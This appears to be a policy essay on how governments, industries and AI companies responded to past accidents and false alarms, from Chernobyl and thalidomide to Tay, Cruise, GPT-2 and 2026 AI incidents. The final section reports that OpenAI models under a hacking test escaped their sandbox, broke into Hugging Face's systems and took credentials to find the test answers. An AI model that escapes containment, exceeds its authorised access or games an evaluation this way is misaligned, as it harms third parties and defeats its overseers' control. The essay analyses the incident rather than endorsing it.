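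*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) found that after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the average country with nuclear power added 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors per year, with most of the fall in democracies. The paper argues that the fossil-fuel industry used the accident against nuclear power, its competitor. In the US Congress, individual politicians cast more anti-nuclear votes when they received more donations from fossil-fuel companies, but only after 1986, and the change was concentrated in close votes. Newspapers that had carried more fossil-fuel advertising also published more anti-nuclear articles after the accident.

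In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began giving many more anti-nuclear speeches in 1987, with an election approaching. The increase did not come in the first few months after the accident, when fear should have been strongest. These members became no more likely to speak about health or clean air, so a general concern for public safety is a poor explanation. They may have acted differently on nuclear power without changing their attitude to risk.

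The study is less convincing on how much Chernobyl itself slowed construction. It counts reactors in operation, and most reactors take many years to build. Those that opened in the late 1980s depended mainly on orders from the 1970s, so cancelled plans alone cannot explain a sharp drop in openings right after April 1986. In the main comparison, anything else that slowed construction after 1986 also counts as an effect of Chernobyl. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* treats the accident as just one of the industry's problems.

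### What abandoning reactors cost

Makarin and colleagues also estimated how many years of life were lost because reactors were not built. They multiplied their lowest estimate, 0.301 fewer reactors per country per year, by 34 countries and 38 years, which gives about 389 missing reactors. They calculated that each new plant would have saved about 816,000 years of life by replacing fossil fuels and so reducing air pollution, for a total of roughly 318 million years. They warn readers not to take this total literally, and they did not estimate the harm that extra reactors might have caused.

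A rough calculation suggests that this omission matters little. Even if the total is a hundred times too high, 3.2 million life years remain. If each of Chernobyl's estimated 9,000 cancer deaths took 20 years of life, the accident caused a loss of 180,000 life years, so the missing reactors would have had to cause about 18 Chernobyls to cancel out the life years they saved. If they had been added steadily over 38 years, they would have run for about 7,600 reactor-years. The world has had three major reactor accidents in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the expected number is about one, probably milder than Chernobyl.

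The calculation leaves out evacuated towns and ruined farmland, and Chernobyl's clean-up alone cost an estimated $68 billion. Even so, giving up reactors looks like a large overreaction on these figures.

*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) studied Japan after the Fukushima accident, when utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels and raised electricity prices by as much as 38% in some regions. Prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power, so the researchers could compare regions. Where electricity became more expensive, people used less of it and more of them died in very cold weather. The paper estimates at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014, compared with around 130 deaths from radiation in one projection. The government was also urging people to save electricity in those years,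 so higher prices may not account for all of the extra deaths.

More than a thousand people, many of them elderly, also died because of the evacuation around Fukushima, which was itself a precaution. Some of the evacuation was surely necessary, since nobody knew at first how bad the release would be, but moving frail patients in a hurry probably killed some who would have been safer staying where they were.

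*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) uses hourly data to model which power stations would have run if Germany had kept its reactors. It estimates that the closures cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version of the study estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year. Policymakers would have to overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident considerably to think the closures worthwhile.

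Supporters of the closures can fairly object that nobody can count the accidents that caution prevented. The calculation above estimates how many were likely, but it relies on the past accident rate, which reflects the precautions people took. After Chernobyl, for instance, engineers modified every reactor of the same design. If governments had ignored the accident, the rate might have been much higher.

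This is a good defence of the repairs, the training and the treaties, which cost little compared with another Chernobyl, but a weaker one of refusing to build newer designs. Makarin and colleagues found that after 1986 the average reactor in a democracy became almost four years older relative to reactors elsewhere, and that older reactors have more accidents. Stopping construction while running old plants for longer may therefore have increased the risk of accidents.

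An industry can be too cautious about one danger and complacent about another. In 2008 engineers at Tokyo Electric calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, far above the plant's defences. Managers asked for more study and did not raise the sea wall.

### The return of nuclear power

In Gallup polls, American support for nuclear power fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016. Makarin and colleagues cite this fall as a sign of how Fukushima affected public opinion, but the timing doesn't fit well. Support was 57% just before the accident and still 57% a year after it. Most of the fall came later, when oil and gas were cheap. By 2025 support was back at 61%.

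Governments have also become more supportive of nuclear power. At the 2023 climate summit more than twenty countries pledged to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and Japan's energy plan of the same year dropped the aim of depending on nuclear power as little as possible. In January 2026 Tokyo Electric restarted a reactor for the first time since the Fukushima accident. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019 because it was losing money, is due to reopen to supply Microsoft with electricity for its data centres.

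This return to nuclear power is evidence against the idea that a frightening accident turns a society against a technology permanently, but it does not prove that the fear faded. Climate change, the loss of Russian gas after 2022 and growing demand for electricity all made nuclear power more valuable, so people may now accept the same danger for a larger benefit. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Chernobyl and Fukushima led the public to associate nuclear accidents with corruption, secrecy and decisions made by too few people. This distrust could last longer than any fear of radiation.

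Living near the accident does not seem to have made the reaction last longer. The Kennan Institute observes that countries closer to Chernobyl seem less affected by its memory than those farther away, and Ukraine came to get more than half its electricity from nuclear plants. But Ukraine had fewer good alternatives to nuclear power than Germany did, which may have mattered more than memory.

Some consequences are harder to reverse than a change in opinion. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, and dismantling them makes a return to nuclear power more expensive every year. A country that stops building reactors also loses the engineers and suppliers who know how. When the United States started building again after its long pause, the cost of a pair of reactors in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion well before they were finished.

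### Thalidomide and the American drug law

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe malformations, often of the arms and legs, before the manufacturer withdrew it in late 1961.

The United States had a near miss with thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, was not satisfied with the evidence that the drug was safe, and kept sending back the company's application to sell it. Only 17 American babies are known to have been harmed, some of them because the company had already given samples to doctors. If Americans had used thalidomide as widely as West Germans did, more than 10,000 babies would probably have been harmed.

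Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying since 1959 to pass a bill dealing largely with drug prices, and it was close to failing when the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's story on its front page in July 1962. Within three months, Congress unanimously passed a rewritten bill that left out most of the provisions on prices.

The new law only partly addressed the problem with thalidomide, which was that the drug was dangerous. It tightened control of drug trials and ended a system in which an application took effect automatically unless the agency objected in time. But its most important change was to make companies prove that new drugs worked. A 1938 law already required them to show that drugs were safe. Congress had passed that law after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people, and Kelsey had used it to stop thalidomide.

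The requirement to prove effectiveness is still in force more than sixty years later. Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency, *Reputation and Power* (2010), shows that its officials had begun to judge effectiveness during the 1950s, so the law confirmed and extended what they were already doing. Carpenter argues that the agency's power rests largely on its reputation as a protector of the public. That gives its staff a strong reason to avoid visible mistakes. Kelsey worked there until 2005, and since 2010 the agency has given an annual award in her name. The award shows new staff, who may know little about thalidomide, what kind of decision the agency honours.

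#### Were approvals too slow?

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the law. The number of new drugs reaching Americans had fallen from about 41 a year in the decade before 1962 to about 16 a year afterward. Peltzman estimated that patients lost more from missing or delayed drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones.

The law caused only part of the decline in new drugs. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, where regulation was looser. This suggests that good ideas were becoming harder to find everywhere. However, Britain had also tightened its controls after thalidomide, so regulation may explain some of its decline too.

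The law also had less visible benefits. When the agency reviewed some 3,400 products approved between 1938 and 1962, it found that more than 1,000 did not work. Critics of the delays often pointed to beta blockers, heart drugs that Europeans received years earlier. One of those drugs, practolol, turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

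Slow reviews are easier to criticise than the demand for proof. In 1992, after years of protest by people with AIDS, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 life years, and that unsafe drugs approved in the same period led to the loss of at most 56,000. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline ran into serious safety problems more often than others.

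The requirement to test whether drugs work was probably not an overreaction, but the long approval delays of the 1970s and 1980s probably were. They lasted for decades partly because patients who die waiting for a drug rarely know its name, while everyone could see the children thalidomide had harmed. People with AIDS changed this by organising and demanding drugs they had read about. Thalidomide came back in 1998, under strict controls, as a treatment for a complication of leprosy.

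### Jesse Gelsinger and gene therapy

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a rare liver disorder that diet and medicine kept under control. In September 1999 he volunteered for a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where doctors infused him with a virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later.

Investigators found that the team had treated him even though his liver function was too poor under the trial's own rules, and had not properly reported side effects in earlier patients. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving high doses of similar viruses. When the US National Institutes of Health checked other trials using the same type of virus, it learned of 691 serious adverse events, of which researchers had reported only 39 promptly. Gene therapists had evidently grown complacent about warning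 signs while nobody had died.

Regulators halted the university's gene therapy trials and demanded closer monitoring elsewhere. Investors left the field, and people who work in it often call the following years a lost decade. The head of the trial, James Wilson, later accepted restrictions until 2010 on leading human studies.

The number of new gene therapy trials worldwide dipped after 1999 but was back near its old level by the mid-2000s, according to the *Journal of Gene Medicine*'s database, so calling the period "lost" exaggerates. The treatments were also not ready. In two trials in Paris and London, doctors corrected a fatal immune disorder in most of 20 children, but five of the children developed leukaemia because the inserted gene had switched on a cancer gene, and one of them died. More enthusiasm in 2000 would probably have led to more deaths as well as more progress.

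European regulators approved their first gene therapy for an inherited disease in 2012, and American regulators followed in 2017. In 2019, a treatment reached American patients with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease whose severe form used to kill most affected children before they turned two. The treatment uses a type of virus that Wilson's laboratory had discovered while looking for something safer.

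Whether the response was an overreaction depends on how much sooner such treatments could have arrived without it, which nobody knows. The new monitoring cost little and addressed a real failure. It is less clear that investors were right to pull out, but they were also reacting to the collapse in technology shares and to years of disappointing results.

A later episode suggests that the field's reaction to deaths has become more measured. In 2025 two teenagers with Duchenne muscular dystrophy died of liver failure after receiving an approved gene therapy. In July the American regulator pressed the therapy's maker to stop deliveries, but within two weeks it allowed them to resume for patients who could still walk, whose risk seemed lower.

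### Asilomar, where the rules came first

Scientists took precautions with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, before anything had gone wrong. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a type of bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and other scientists were alarmed, so Berg postponed the work. In 1974 he and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments.

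About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. These precautions included sealed laboratories for the most dangerous experiments and bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. The NIH turned these principles into detailed rules in 1976 and banned some experiments. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of Harvard's work for several months, and members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research.

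None of the bills passed, so the NIH could still revise its own rules without asking Congress. By the time Congress might have acted, tests had shown that the standard laboratory bacterium survived poorly in the human gut and was very unlikely to start an epidemic. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

Recombinant DNA research has caused no known epidemic in the decades since. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake. Others credit the precautions. Both views can explain why no accidents occurred under the strict rules, but the absence of accidents after the NIH relaxed them is better evidence that the danger had always been small.

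The Asilomar precautions were still probably reasonable given what people knew in 1975. Nobody could reliably estimate the risk, an epidemic could have killed a great many people, and the precautions delayed most work by only a year or two. Keeping the 1976 rules until the 1990s would have been harder to justify.

The advisory committee that the NIH created in 1974 to deal with recombinant DNA outlived that purpose. It later took on gene therapy, and had reviewed the trial in which Gelsinger died. It continued to review individual gene therapy proposals, though fewer over time, until 2019. For AI, the more useful lesson is that an agency can loosen guidelines as evidence arrives, while a statute with no review date may stay strict because nobody has a strong enough reason to reopen it. Any new AI bill is therefore worth checking for a review date.

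### The accidents that changed nothing

These cases are all famous because rules changed after them. In July 1979, less than four months after Three Mile Island, a dam failed at a uranium mill at Church Rock, New Mexico, and sent about 94 million gallons of radioactive waste water into a river that Navajo families used for their animals. The spill released more radioactivity than Three Mile Island had, but hardly anyone outside the region remembers it, and it had no comparable effect on American nuclear policy.

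An influenza strain that had disappeared in the 1950s returned in 1977 and spread around the world. It had changed so little that many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Congress was debating hypothetical epidemics from recombinant DNA at the time, but the pandemic led to no comparable effort to regulate work with ordinary viruses.

Writers who look to history for lessons about AI seldom choose such cases. The Option Space picked well-documented events that people in AI governance already discussed, though it included some that led to little international cooperation. The AI Impacts catalogue would miss any accident that no activist took up. A full list of the accidents that might have changed the rules is hard to compile outside fields such as aviation, where investigators routinely examine serious accidents.

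Without such a list, nobody can say how often a serious accident leads to lasting regulation. DeLeo and colleagues report that single events usually don't lead to new policy, which tends to follow only after experience of a problem has built up. If so, the famous cases exaggerate how strongly governments will react to any one AI incident. They also make overreaction look more common than it is, because complacency after an accident produces no new law for historians to study.

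## Earlier AI failures and false alarms, and the habits they left

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, lists more than a thousand incidents, but few people in the field could name twenty of them. Most of the ones they remember embarrassed a large company or ended a project, so we can't use them to estimate how often an incident leaves a lasting habit.

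### Google's missing gorillas

In 2015, soon after Google launched its Photos app, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as gorillas. Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label. Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported that gorillas and some other primates were still missing from the app's vocabulary. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) described a test with 44 pictures in which Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. The only primates it recognised were lemurs.

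The block had lasted eight years, while image recognition improved enormously. A Google spokesman said the label's benefit did not outweigh the risk of harm. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, had supported removing the label "at least for a while". Few people need software to find gorillas in their photos, so the block was hardly an overreaction. Less obviously, it also kept users from telling whether Google had fixed the underlying fault, which former employees traced to a shortage of Black people in the training pictures and too little testing before launch.

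Google may also have kept the block because the fault was still there. The *Times* reported that Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests years later. *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* (Kayser-Bril) describes systems at both companies that labelled dark-skinned figures as animals. A persistent fault might have led even a company that had not been through the 2015 incident to block the label.

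Apple's photo search also failed to find primates, although the scandal had involved Google. Apple may have learned from its rival's embarrassment, which the Amsterdam lenders of 1772 mostly failed to do, or it may have found the same fault in its own tests. Apple declined to comment. Amazon's app did show gorillas and various other primates.

Whoever removed the gorilla block would take a risk and gain almost nothing. It isn't clear whether the block still applies in 2026, but Google still blocks some searches. In August, Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reported that the app refused searches for "cannabis" and "marijuana" but found the same pictures under "hemp".

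### Tay and the caution that ended with ChatGPT

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users taught it to praise Hitler and insult feminists, and Microsoft took it down within a day. The company then set up an unusual amount of internal oversight to prevent a repeat. IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* describes an advisory committee on AI ethics, set up in 2017, and an Office of Responsible AI, created later because the committee could not enforce anything. The office reviews sensitive uses of AI, such as systems that could deny somebody a loan or cause physical harm.

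Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, later called Tay "one of the catalyzing events" for this work (Mollman, 2023, *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*). He said this the week Microsoft launched a new Bing chatbot, when a story about learning from a mistake was good publicity. Microsoft might have written some of its rules without Tay, since other large technology companies were writing similar ones in those years. Google published AI principles in 2018, after its staff protested against a military contract and the public disliked a demonstration of an AI that made phone calls without identifying itself as an AI.

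According to Scott, Microsoft's staff put up less resistance when OpenAI offered them a much more powerful model because they had practised dealing with the risks. If he is right, Tay, a humiliating but survivable failure, made the company bolder, much as moderate exposure to disasters in childhood seems to have made some chief executives bolder.

That boldness soon caused trouble. Within days of its launch, the Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, told a *New York Times* reporter to leave his wife. Scott said that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". But Fortune (2023) found that months earlier, a previous version had called a user in India "delusional or paranoid". Windows Central's *Backlash erupts as Microsoft cuts AI ethics staff* relays a report by the newsletter Platformer that Microsoft had meanwhile cut a separate ethics team from 30 people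 to about seven. The company replied that its total responsible AI staff had grown over six years, which could be true despite the cut. The offices and rules that followed Tay survived, but the people applying them were under very different pressure.

Tay also seems to have made companies other than Microsoft more cautious. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) describes the technology giants as "skittish" since Tay and similar debacles, and Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* (2023) links such missteps to their reluctance to release advanced systems. The caution lasted until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than six years after Tay. Google then declared a "code red" and proposed a faster route through its safety reviews, while Meta employees circulated memos asking for quicker approvals.

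Memories of Tay can explain only part of the delay. A chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and it could make Google liable for what the answer contains. Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's ethics team, thought the company had too little to gain from risking its reputation. Companies' caution also varied. Meta left its chatbot BlenderBot online after it made racist comments in August 2022, but that November the company withdrew Galactica, a tool for summarising research, after three days of criticism.

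ChatGPT's release in November 2022 quickly made companies less cautious about releasing chatbots, but it made governments more cautious about AI. Nothing about Tay had changed, but companies now had much more to lose by waiting. Executives also had new evidence that the public would forgive a chatbot's mistakes. Some may have decided that the risk was lower than they had thought, while others may have seen the same risk as before and chosen to take it. The Option Space credits the attention to ChatGPT with amendments to the EU's AI Act and with new government institutes for AI safety.

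Knowing about Tay did not protect a newer company from a similar failure. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", as The Intercept (2025) reported. In NYU Tandon's *Grok controversies raise questions about moderating, regulating AI content*, the researcher Julia Stoyanovich says the problem was much the same as with Tay, although the technology was different. Musk founded xAI in 2023, so it had no comparable failure in its own past, which may explain the weak safeguards. But he had also wanted a chatbot with fewer restraints than its rivals, and that alone could explain them.

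### Why Cruise stopped and Waymo kept growing

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Three weeks later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) said that the cars were dangerous and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

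The second ground offers another explanation for what followed. Cruise hired a law firm to investigate and published a summary of the findings. The day after the accident, staff had played, or tried to play, a video of the whole accident to officials, but never mentioned the dragging aloud. In three meetings, internet problems stopped the video from playing properly, according to Luu's notes on the report. The law firm found no proof of deliberate deception, but it called the suspension a "proverbial self-inflicted wound", in a passage quoted by EV inFocus' *Cruise criticism sounds warning to AV industry*. If Cruise had described the dragging immediately, it might have kept its permits, or lost them for a shorter time.

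Cruise lost its co-founders and nine other leaders, and laid off 24% of its workforce, CBT News reported. GM executives promised for more than a year that the robotaxis would return (Mathews, 2024), but GM stopped funding them in December 2024. GM (2024) attributed the decision to the cost of expansion and growing competition, and did not mention the accident. Cruise was losing a great deal of money and GM might have given up anyway, but a year off the road must have made it harder to compete. GM still planned to develop self-driving technology for the cars it sells to private buyers, so any lasting aversion was limited to the robotaxi business.

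Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, kept its permits. San Francisco's government had wanted limits on the whole industry, and the City Attorney repeated that demand, without success, in *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), issued the day Cruise was suspended. By September 2026 Waymo was giving a record 1.53 million rides a month in California, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company operates in 15 American cities.

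Arizona had followed the same pattern after a worse accident. In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe. The governor suspended Uber's tests, but Waymo opened a commercial service in the Phoenix area nine months after her death. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. In both states officials treated the accident as evidence about only the company involved. That is reasonable only if the companies' cars and management differ enough that the others don't share the fault.

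California's regulators may since have become quicker to act. On 11 November 2026 they barred Waymo from freeways as an "imminent hazard", after three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone and another tried to drive around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so this time the regulators responded to near misses. They may have had Cruise in mind, but Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, offers a simpler reason: similar incidents had led to a restriction in May, and Waymo's corrections had not stopped them.

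Waymo's overall safety record doesn't show that the ban is excessive. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over 270 million miles, but an average over all roads is a poor guide to how safely its cars drive around people repairing a freeway, and the software has changed repeatedly over those miles. The ban covers only the setting where the cars kept failing, and Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. The ban also does fairly little harm to Waymo's business. During the previous freeway pause, its California rides in July and August ran about 9% below June's rate, by Hubbard's calculation, and they reached their record in the month after.

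### What the AI winters taught researchers not to say

Researchers have also formed habits after AI did much less than they had promised. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British research council that AI had fallen far short of such hopes, and the government then stopped funding AI research at all but a few universities. American military agencies cut their AI funding at about the same time. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, but disappeared again when the market for them collapsed late in the decade. These collapses in funding are known as AI winters.

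Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank had lived through the first AI winter, and that experience led them to warn colleagues at a 1984 conference that enthusiasm had run out of control and another collapse was coming. Their warning proved accurate when the market for specialised AI computers crashed three years later.

The longer-lasting habit was a reluctance to mention the field's original goal. John Markoff wrote in the *New York Times* in 2005 that at the low point some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like wild-eyed dreamers. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that people who talked about human-level AI in the early 2000s were seen as part of the lunatic fringe, and that the subject still made conference audiences roll their eyes in 2010. Legg was a teenager during the second winter. If some people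 in those audiences were about his age, they had learned the taboo from older colleagues.

Some of this reluctance was good judgement. Two decades of failed predictions are evidence that a problem is hard, so a researcher had good reason to lower their estimate in 1990. Funders also rewarded modest promises. From 1969 the US Congress pushed military agencies towards research with direct military uses, so a sensible applicant wrote about speech recognition instead of thinking machines, whatever they privately believed.

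The habit of avoiding talk of human-level AI probably also fed complacency about its dangers, because people who are embarrassed to mention it can't easily discuss what it might do wrong. The taboo weakened as money and results returned, and the largest AI companies now say openly that they aim to build it.

Geoffrey Hinton's career shows that the AI winters did not fix everyone's views for life. He began his doctorate in Edinburgh in 1972, just before the Lighthill report. In 2023 he left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers, and said he no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. His case is unusual, however, because he kept working on neural networks through decades when few others believed in them. The people whom the winters discouraged most left the field, and nobody interviews them about the winters now.

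### GPT-2 and the price of an early warning

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. It published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

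Many researchers thought the company was exaggerating to get publicity, and headlines about an AI "too dangerous to release" added to their suspicion. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joked that by the same reasoning people should stop having babies, since any of them might grow up to spread lies. By August, two graduate students had built their own version of the full model with about $50,000 of computing.

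GPT-2 was a false alarm when judged by the harm OpenAI had warned of. The delay in its full release lasted only nine months and mostly inconvenienced researchers. OpenAI had presented the staged release as an experiment under uncertainty, and researchers at Cornell University used that time to measure how believable people found the program's articles. Readers gave the full model 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 they gave the next largest. This was useful evidence that releasing the last version would add little risk.

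OpenAI's habit of withholding its models far outlasted the reason it first gave. It offered GPT-3 in 2020 only through a paid service, and did not release the weights of another large language model until August 2025. Safety may have been one motive, but the company had created a for-profit arm in March 2019 and taken $1 billion from Microsoft that July, so it also had a commercial reason to sell access to its models rather than give them away.

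Critics of AI safety came to use GPT-2 as a standard example of crying wolf. The episode also affected some of those who gave the warning. Jack Clark, who directed policy at OpenAI in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that OpenAI had been broadly right about the kinds of misuse but wrong about when they would arrive. He said the experience had left him warier of policies that depend on confident predictions. This is one man's account, written five years later, but the change he describes did not obviously benefit him, which makes it more believable than most companies' accounts of what they have learned.

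### The deepfake wave of 2024

More than sixty countries held national elections in 2024, and many people expected deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with AI, to disrupt them. That January, the World Economic Forum's survey of experts ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The same month, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary.

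Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London tracked AI interference in elections through the year. By May they had identified it in only 19 of the 112 national elections they examined, and in November they reported no evidence that it had measurably changed the US result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 election deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive. Some were jokes, and others were campaign material, such as a candidate's speech in another language. They judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta said that AI content was less than 1% of the election misinformation its fact-checkers had rated, though Meta had an interest in a low number.

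All these studies could count only the fakes that somebody noticed. Precautions may also have helped. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused about 250,000 requests for pictures of the American candidates in the month before the vote. But the researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had given a good reason for calm in 2023, before the election. They argued that plenty of false stories already existed and few people went looking for more.

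In laboratory experiments, people who experience a cancelled threat tend to fear the next one less, but legislators showed little sign of this. About twenty American states had laws on political deepfakes by the 2024 election, and more passed them in 2025, after researchers had published their reassuring results. Some legislators may have thought the danger was only delayed, and others may have supported the bills because they were popular and protected politicians. Courts have done more to limit these laws than the false alarm has. In 2025 a federal judge struck down two of California's laws, one for violating free speech protections and the other for conflicting with a federal statute.

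This uneventful result deserves limited weight because it covers only one year of elections and the image and voice generators available then. A campaign adviser who concludes from it that deepfakes never matter makes the same mistake as an engineer who trusts a stronger system because a weaker one had a safe record.

### Two memories of the internet

When American legislators explain their views on AI, they often cite one of two earlier experiences. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, opened a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 by saying that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and must not repeat the mistake with AI. Josh Hawley, a Republican, has drawn much the same lesson. On this view, Congress waited until social media companies were too rich and too widely used to control, and the delay harmed children.

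At a hearing on 8 May 2025, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, promised an AI bill modelled on how Congress and President Clinton had treated the early internet in the 1990s. Clinton's administration had argued in a 1997 framework for online commerce that private companies should lead and that officials should avoid unnecessary restrictions. Cruz often points out that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50% larger. But population growth, energy prices and exchange rates all contributed to that gap, and his comparison can't separate their effects from those of internet policy.

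The two memories partly concern the same law, Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996 to protect websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. As with a near miss, people draw opposite lessons from it depending on what they count as the outcome. Admirers of the 1990s credit it with the growth of the American internet, while critics of social media blame it for letting companies ignore the harm on their sites. In June 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill to deny AI companies Section 230's protection.

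Either experience or party could explain the lessons the two men drew. As Connecticut's attorney general, Blumenthal spent years pressing MySpace and Facebook to protect children, while Cruz was in his twenties for most of the 1990s. But each man's lesson also matches his party's usual view of regulation, and a politician who had already decided how to vote would look for this kind of comparison, as Truman may have done over Korea. Statements that cut across party lines, like Hawley's, are somewhat better evidence of experience effects. A record of what legislators of the same party and similar districts had said about regulation before they dealt with a social media company would be better still.

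Votes are just as hard to interpret. In the summer of 2025 Cruz led an attempt to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. When a compromise with a fellow Republican collapsed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Cruz voted with the majority, though he had presumably not changed his mind about the lessons of the 1990s.

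## Polls, laws and company conduct after the AI incidents of 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 are only months old, so the evidence on them covers first reactions, not whether those reactions will last. It took eight years to learn how long Google's caution about gorillas would last. The early evidence is still useful because people remember poorly how worried they were before an event, and pollsters had asked several of their questions before the most serious incident, in July.

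### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had caught an autonomous AI agent inside some of its systems. The agent had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It told law enforcement about the break-in without knowing whose agent it was.

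Five days later, OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models were responsible. The company had been testing how well they could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype. They left the test environment, which should have kept them off the internet, and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

By 28 July OpenAI had found that its models had also got into four accounts on other services during the July break-in, and a few more during other tests, though it had found nothing else as serious. The Express Tribune reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the July break-in. Someone who counts these events as one accident should raise their estimate of the risk less than someone who counts them as several.

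### Loss of control, carelessness or publicity

Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, treated the incident as a loss of control, though OpenAI's announcement did not use the word "rogue". The facts partly support Fatimah's reading. OpenAI had asked its models to solve a hacking test, but not to break into another company, and at first neither company knew what was happening.

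The incident also looks like an ordinary mistake by a careless operator. OpenAI told its models to hack, switched off safeguards and relied on a barrier that failed. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" at OpenAI. According to the article, the incident was still expected to raise questions about liability.

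These two readings are compatible, but they call for different precautions. If the main problem was the barrier, OpenAI needs better barriers, but if it was the models' willingness to go to extremes to pass a test, a stronger barrier will work only until the models can get through that one too.

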